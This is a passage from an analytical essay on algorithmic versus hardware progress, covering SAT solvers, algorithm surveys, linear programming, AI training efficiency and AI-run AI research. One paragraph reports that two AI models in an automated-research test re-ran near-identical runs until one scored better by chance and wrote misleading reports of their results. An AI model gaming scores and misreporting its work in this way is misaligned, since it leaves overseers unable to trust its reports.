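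### Old programs on new computers

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (2020), Johannes Fichte, Markus Hecher and Stefan Szeider directly compared progress in algorithms with progress in hardware. They tested solvers for satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables makes a logical formula true. Engineers use these solvers to check chip designs, among other things. The researchers ran solvers from two generations on computers from 1999 and 2019, allowing 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

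| Solver | Year | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 1996 | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff | 2001 | 48 | 71 |
| siege | 2003 | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose | 2016 | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL | 2019 | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 | 2019 | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers solved 77 to 106 problems on the old computer, and the old solvers solved 71 to 93 on the new one. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, but cautioned that other problems and solvers might give a different result.

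Several features of the test favoured software. Developers had widely used these problems to tune solvers, the problems had to be small enough for the old computer, and each solver could use only one processor core, which left most of the 2019 machine's parallel capacity idle. The results therefore support little more than the claim that software and hardware improved at roughly the same rate.

The contributions of hardware and algorithms also do not simply add up. The new computer let Grasp solve three more problems and let MapleSat19 solve 118 more. Part of the better algorithm's value depended on having a better machine, so there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

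### A survey of 113 problems

All of this evidence comes from fields that somebody had a reason to measure. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson of MIT tried to cover algorithms in general. They used 57 textbooks and nearly 1,140 research papers to compile the history of 113 "algorithm families", each made up of the methods for solving one problem exactly. The family for sorting a list, for example, has 25 members.

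Sherry and Thompson compared algorithms by how the number of steps grows with problem size, leaving out constant factors. To sort n items, bubble sort takes about n² steps and merge sort about n log₂ n. Replacing bubble sort with merge sort therefore gives a gain of about 100-fold for a thousand items and 50,000-fold for a million. They converted such gains into an annual rate over the years since the first algorithm in the family, and compared it with the rate of improvement on a standard benchmark of processor speed.

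About half of the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14 percent had improved so much that people could use them in entirely new ways. For problems of moderate size, only 30 to 43 percent of the families had improved at least as fast as hardware. Thompson says in MIT's *How quickly do algorithms improve* that algorithms become substantially more important than hardware as problems grow to billions or trillions of data points.

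The biggest gains are possible where the first known method takes exponentially many steps. This was true of 31 percent of the families, according to Algorithm Wiki's *Historical Origins*, part of the MIT group's website. With 50 items, a method that takes 2⁵⁰ steps needs about a quadrillion, while one that takes 50³ needs 125,000. Chips could not improve that much in a few years. Some families improved greatly and others not at all, so a few examples are a poor guide to the whole, as the group notes in Algorithm Wiki's *Improvement Rankings*. This applies to both the council's production plan and Kurzweil's 64-point grid.

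The survey gives the best available answer to the general question, and that answer goes against the strong reading of Kurzweil's 2011 evidence. But counting steps by formula misses most of what Bixby and Koch measured, because a far better implementation of the simplex algorithm has the same worst-case formula as a poor one. The survey also gives every algorithm family equal weight, regardless of how much people use it.

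### Problems that cannot improve further

Some algorithms have stopped improving because they are provably close to the best possible. For example, a list of n items can start in n! different orders (n! is the product of all whole numbers up to n), and a sorting method has to tell them apart. Comparing two items has two possible outcomes, so in the worst case it rules out no more than half of the remaining orders. Any method that sorts by comparisons therefore needs at least log₂(n!) of them in the worst case, or about 18.5 million for a million items. Merge sort, which dates from 1945, needs at most about 19 million.

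A result like this is called a lower bound. *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (Li, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) reports that for about half of the problems one MIT group examined, the best algorithm already matches the lower bound apart from a constant factor. A problem can reach this point after large gains, as the grid equations did. But future gains from exact algorithms for these problems are limited, and extrapolating past growth rates would not reveal that limit.

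One way to avoid a lower bound is to accept a slightly wrong answer. The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of stops. An exact solution for 85,900 stops took 136 years of processor time. An approximate method can find a route through 100,000 stops in minutes, guaranteed to be at most one and a half times as long as the shortest one.

Li and colleagues looked for gains from approximation in 118 problems and found them in only about 20 percent. Those gains could be enormous, and between a quarter and a third of the problems with no known fast exact method had a fast approximate one. But at any given problem size and tolerance for error, 85 to 90 percent of the problems showed no noticeable speed-up, so approximation widens the gap between the problems that improve most and the rest.

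Neural networks also give approximate answers, so Li and colleagues argue that if few classical problems have approximate methods with guarantees, many functions that AI systems learn will probably lack guarantees too. This is a reason to doubt the reliability of such systems more than their usefulness. People solve problems every day with no guarantee of coming within a fixed distance of the best answer, and Kurzweil's forecast doesn't require machines to have one.

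### A theorem about linear programming

On November 24, 2026, OpenAI released AI-found solutions to two problems. In "The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!" (November 2026), the researcher Sophie Huiberts calls them the two big open problems in optimization. One solution is a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming, the field that supplied Kurzweil's figure. The number of arithmetic steps in such an algorithm grows no faster than some fixed power of the numbers of variables and constraints, however many digits the data contain.

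A proof that an algorithm runs in polynomial time limits how fast its worst-case running time grows with the size of the problem, but doesn't show how long the algorithm takes on a real problem. An algorithm that needed n⁶ steps for n variables would be polynomial, yet with a million variables it could take 10³⁶ steps, or about 30 billion years on a machine that performs a billion billion steps a second.

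Linear programming has had one theoretical breakthrough that did not make solvers faster. In 1979 Leonid Khachiyan proved that the ellipsoid method, which encloses the solution in a shrinking oval region, solves linear programs in polynomial time, though the number of steps depends on the number of digits in the input. Bixby writes that practitioners quickly abandoned it, and *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023) reports that serious attempts to make it perform satisfactorily have all failed. Narendra Karmarkar's polynomial-time method of 1984 did better. AT&T largely failed to sell a system built on it, but related methods became standard, and the competition revived work on the simplex algorithm, which led to much of the gain that Bixby later measured.

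The simplex algorithm shows that a method can be fast in practice without a good worst-case guarantee. OpenAI's other solution disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, according to which a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Gil Kalai's "The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False..." (November 2026) reports the disproof, which passed the proof checker Lean. Some pairs of corners therefore have no short path between them, so no rule for choosing edges can make the simplex algorithm quick on every problem. This worst-case result does not slow down the solvers that engineers already use.

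To measure any speed-up from the new algorithm, somebody would have to program it and time it against CPLEX and Gurobi on a library of real problems. That can take decades. Ralph Gomory devised cutting planes for whole-number problems in the 1950s, but they became part of a systematic overhaul of CPLEX only in 1998, in a release that made the solver about ten times faster.

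## Where did AI's better software come from, and how much of it depended on hardware?

The most important part of Kurzweil's reply was his plan to get the software of intelligence by reverse-engineering the brain, which he expected to take about twenty years. He supported this plan with an argument about the size of the genome. Human DNA has about three billion pairs of chemical letters, each of which can take four forms and so holds two bits, for a total of roughly 750 million bytes. Much of that is repetition, and in his 2006 response to the writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil estimated that it compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes, about the size of a large computer program. If the genome contains the brain's design, the design can't be bigger than the genome. He concluded that the design is about a billion times simpler than the finished brain, which grows by applying the same rules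 over and over with some randomness.

The calculation puts an upper limit on the length of the design but doesn't measure how hard the design is to find. The genome specifies proteins rather than the brain's circuits, and a working mind appears only after cells have built a brain from those proteins and the brain has spent years learning.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott reviewed the book in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006). The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied to the review, and Proulx (2007) summarized his reply. According to Proulx, McDermott objected that people would still not understand human intelligence even if they scanned a brain into a computer. Goertzel thought that machines might become intelligent sooner by learning from people. He imagined talking parrots in the online world Second Life that would learn language from thousands of users.

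When the twenty years ended in 2025, detailed working models of several hundred human brain regions were still far from complete. Neuroscientists had complete wiring diagrams only for very small brains. In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published one for an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons. In April 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a wiring diagram does not show how each connection changes as the animal learns.

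Developers instead built AI by training a large neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights, to predict the next word in enormous quantities of text. In a letter to Commentary answering a review by Kevin Shapiro, Kurzweil had dismissed the idea that AI worked by "trial and error", writing that most useful problems have far too many possible solutions for that. Training avoids this problem because the computer can calculate, after each wrong prediction, which way to adjust every weight to make the error smaller.

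Artificial neurons loosely imitate real ones, so the brain did contribute something. But the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, came from Google engineers working on translation in 2017, not from brain scans. What happened was closer to Goertzel's parrots than to Kurzweil's plan. McDermott's objection also turned out to matter less than it seemed, since developers have built capable systems without understanding in detail how the trained networks work.

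In 2006 Kurzweil wrote that reverse-engineering the brain was "not the only source of intelligent algorithms" and until recently had not been a major one. He described his analysis as something like an "existence proof", since the brain shows that methods for intelligence exist and can therefore be found. That argument still holds even though the plan to reverse-engineer the brain failed, but it gives no basis for predicting when such methods will be found. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) he kept his dates of 2029 for human-level AI and 2045 for the singularity. He put neural networks at the center of his account of recent progress, and explained that the idea was decades old but had lacked enough cheap computation.

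### Measuring better training

That explanation is about hardware, but training methods improved too. Researchers compare methods by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations each needs to produce a model of a given quality. Suppose an old method needs 10²⁰ operations to reach a certain score and a new one needs 2 × 10¹⁹. The new method then has a compute-equivalent gain of five. Its users can reach the same score with one-fifth of the compute, or use as much compute as before to train a model that would have needed five times as much with the old method.

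Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown made an early measurement of software progress in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*. They found that by 2019 a network could match the score of AlexNet, which won an image-recognition contest in 2012, with 44 times less training compute. At Kurzweil's rate of one doubling a year, hardware price-performance would have improved 128-fold over those seven years, more than software did in this case.

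In "Algorithmic progress in language models", Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) analysed hundreds of published language models and estimated that efficiency rose about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Kurzweil's hardware trend, a doubling every year, would give about a 2,000-fold gain over those eleven years, so training methods seemed to have improved faster than even he projected for hardware.

The estimate relies on a statistical model that assumes software quality depends only on the date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Ho called that assumption "clearly false" because some laboratories have better methods than others. He also cited Parker Whitfill's criticism that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times lower.

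### Two changes that needed scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They trained small Transformers, swapped components for older versions one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model then needed. Most swaps less than doubled it. Moving from a long short-term memory network (LSTM), the type of network that preceded the Transformer, to a modern Transformer with all the tested improvements gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7, so the effects of the improvements partly overlapped. Even with published estimates for other innovations, such as better data, the total gain stayed below 100-fold.

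To test whether the missing gain appears only in bigger models, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. An LSTM reads text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward, while a Transformer can compare the words of a passage directly with one another. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower level, which takes more compute.

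For each design, the part of the error that training can remove shrinks roughly as a power of the compute C, as aC⁻ᵅ for the LSTM and bC⁻ᵝ for the Transformer. Setting the two equal shows that the Transformer's gain is proportional to C raised to the power 1 − α/β. The Transformer has the larger exponent, so its gain grows with compute, which makes the improvement scale-dependent. If 1 − α/β were a quarter, for example, ten thousand times more compute would make the gain ten times larger. Transformers with and without the refinements added after 2017 had nearly the same exponent, so those refinements help about equally at any scale.

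Gundlach and colleagues identified one other scale-dependent change, in how developers balance model size against training data. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer can train a bigger model on less text or a smaller model on more. OpenAI's 2020 guidelines favoured bigger models, whereas DeepMind's 2022 "Chinchilla" study found that developers should increase model size and data in equal proportion. The two approaches are about equally efficient for the small models OpenAI had tested, but the difference grows for larger ones.

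Extrapolating to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² operations, gives a total gain of 3,360.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements that work at any scale | 2.6 | 12% |

Because the gains multiply, each change's share is measured on a logarithmic scale. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of the total on that scale. The reconstructed total is still 6.5 times smaller than Ho's figure, and better data or many small innovations might explain the difference.

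An algorithmic gain that depends on scale has no single growth rate, because the rate depends on the older method used for comparison. For example, a series of modern Transformers might have a bigger compute budget each year. These models use a "mixture of experts", which activates only part of the network for each word and gives a gain of about a factor of two over an ordinary Transformer. That gain stays the same every year, so measured progress over the ordinary Transformer is zero. Compared with an LSTM, however, the same models improve by 63 percent a year without any new invention, because the LSTM falls further behind as budgets grow. The algorithmic gains on Kurzweil's grid equations also depended on scale, which Shaw and Richards recognized when they tied such gains to problem size.

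Some of what researchers count as better software therefore comes from having more hardware. If training budgets stopped growing, developers would keep the Transformer's existing advantage, but it would no longer increase. A developer limited to 10¹⁶ operations would have seen only about a 20-fold gain over the whole period, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law gives in ten years. Finding new ideas may also require hardware, because an idea that helps only at scale can look unremarkable in a small test. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a team at the University of Chicago reported that the biggest past advances took large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

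Software gains that depend on more computing power fit Kurzweil's hardware-based forecast, but he was forecasting how much computing a fixed sum of money would buy. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If price-performance doubled every year, it would supply a factor of two, and developers would have to make up the rest by spending more or training for longer. Some of the software gains therefore came from larger budgets, which can stop growing before chips stop improving.

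The extrapolation is the weakest part of the argument. The largest LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, so the 2023 figure extrapolates about five orders of magnitude beyond them, and a small error in the LSTM's exponent would change it greatly. Researchers have also spent years learning to tune large Transformers but very little time on large LSTMs, so better tuning of LSTMs might narrow the gap. Epoch AI also points out that models improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which scale-dependence alone cannot explain.

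### Data, prices and newer estimates

Better data may be one source of the improvement. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, combined seven published training recipes, one for each year from 2019 to 2025, with seven public text collections from the same years. They trained models with up to 10¹⁹ operations and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. Newer data alone gave a 12-fold gain, and newer recipes alone gave a 3.7-fold gain. Together they gave a gain of about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year. The earliest collection contained only web pages that Reddit users had recommended, while the newest covers far more of the web and was filtered by a trained classifier to keep the useful parts.

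Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on models hardly mattered. Many changes to model design stop large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that small experiments cannot show. Careful filtering of training data may also matter less for large models, which have enough capacity to learn from mediocre text.

Prices offer another way to measure efficiency. In *The Price of Progress*, which first appeared in late 2025, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) tracked the cost of reaching a given score on tests of science, mathematics and programming. Between April 2024 and November 2025, that cost fell five- to tenfold a year. To exclude changes in profit margins, they looked only at models that any company can download and run. After they divided out the falling price of hardware, a drop of about threefold a year remained, which they attributed to better algorithms. Meanwhile,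 the cost of running the best available models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because developers made them bigger and let them reason for longer. Lanier had complained that software used up every improvement in hardware. In this case, bigger models and longer reasoning used up the gains in efficiency too, though users got more capable models in return.

The threefold rate applies to running models, while Ho's applies to training them. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) points out that both are close to a guess of fourfold a year by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, but the agreement means little because the two rates measure different things. Running costs fall partly through distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities with 3 percent of the training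 compute, though the larger model had to be trained first.

Other recent estimates are much further apart. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible and found a gain of about 1.6-fold a year with data and model size fixed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by a factor of 700 in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. For models at the frontier of algorithmic quality, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives about ninefold a year, with a range from 3 to 40. The highest figure comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

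| Source | What it measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models with newer data and recipes | 1.57× |
| Gundlach | Small models with fixed data and size | 1.6× |
| Gundlach and colleagues (training) | Models at the typical scale of their year, 2012–2023 | 2.1× |
| Gundlach and colleagues (prices) | Cost of running models, 2024–2025 | 3× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Training of frontier models | 9× |
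| Epoch AI | All training, as a best guess | 10× |
| MIRI | Catching up with an ability that another model already has | 60× |

The low figures come from controlled experiments on small models, and the high ones from comparisons of released models, whose training compute is often uncertain and which may have learned from one another. Fitting trends to a handful of released models is so unreliable that it has occasionally produced rates of 30,000-fold a year. Ho's best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 50, which excludes the two lowest figures in the table and the highest. But he finds tenfold hard to believe, because it implies a millionfold gain between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released almost six years later, and their designs do not look different enough to explain that.

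The estimate that software for large models improves two- or threefold a year seems well supported. That rate at least matches the hardware trend Kurzweil was counting on, and it exceeds the rate he predicted for software. It is much less certain that such gains would continue on a fixed stock of chips.

### AI research done by AI

AI systems now do some of the work of improving AI, which could speed up software progress without more hardware. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) judge in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities this work requires are growing fast and becoming harder to measure.

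Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, tested one of those abilities, choosing experiments, on eight open-ended problems such as selecting training data or fine-tuning a model. The AI under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a second, fixed AI wrote and ran the code. Each attempt had 40 hours on one high-end graphics chip. They also gave the problems to 24 human experts, at least two per problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. If an expert needed 20 hours to reach a score and the AI needed 10, the AI had a compute multiplier of two.

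Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 achieved a multiplier of 2.3 (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37) at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Among leading models, the multiplier doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. These software gains can substitute for better hardware, because an AI that needs half as many hours of experiments is worth as much to a laboratory as a chip that runs them twice as fast.

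The quality of the final results doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, without the same acceleration. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 submissions and found no component in the models' work that was missing from the published literature, though the same was true of the human experts' work. When the scoring method was hidden on four problems, as it often is in real research, the multipliers of two models fell by half or more, although with so few problems the drop could be chance.

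*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to develop a new training technique, then compared the results with a recent human method that neither had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement, after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older techniques. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical runs until one scored better by chance, and both wrote misleading reports of their results. Newer models that apparently knew the human method from their training data did better but still fell short of it, so the models had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as finding one.

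One human paper is a small sample, and it set a high standard, since most research projects do not produce a notable new method. Still, the two tests agree fairly well that AI is already good at finding improvements when it can score each attempt, and much weaker at inventing new methods. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reaches a similar conclusion from two case studies. Searching efficiently among known methods can produce many useful gains, but the reconstruction by Gundlach and colleagues suggests that most past progress at large scale came from one new design, the Transformer.

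Economists have tried to estimate whether AI's contribution could become self-sustaining, with progress accelerating even if the number of chips and human researchers stayed fixed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that this would require each one-point rise on an index of AI capability to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point since coding agents arrived is 9 percent and rising. Tadepalli (2026) finds self-sustaining acceleration in 49 percent of the simulations in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The largest source of uncertainty is the rate of efficiency progress. Acceleration never happens in the fifth of simulations where efficiency improves most slowly, but it happens in 85 percent of the fifth where efficiency improves fastest.

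Tadepalli's model counts only the chips that run the automated researchers. It leaves out the possibility that a shortage of compute for training or experiments could slow their work. If the largest software gains require ever larger training runs, self-sustaining acceleration on a fixed stock of chips is less likely than the simulations suggest.
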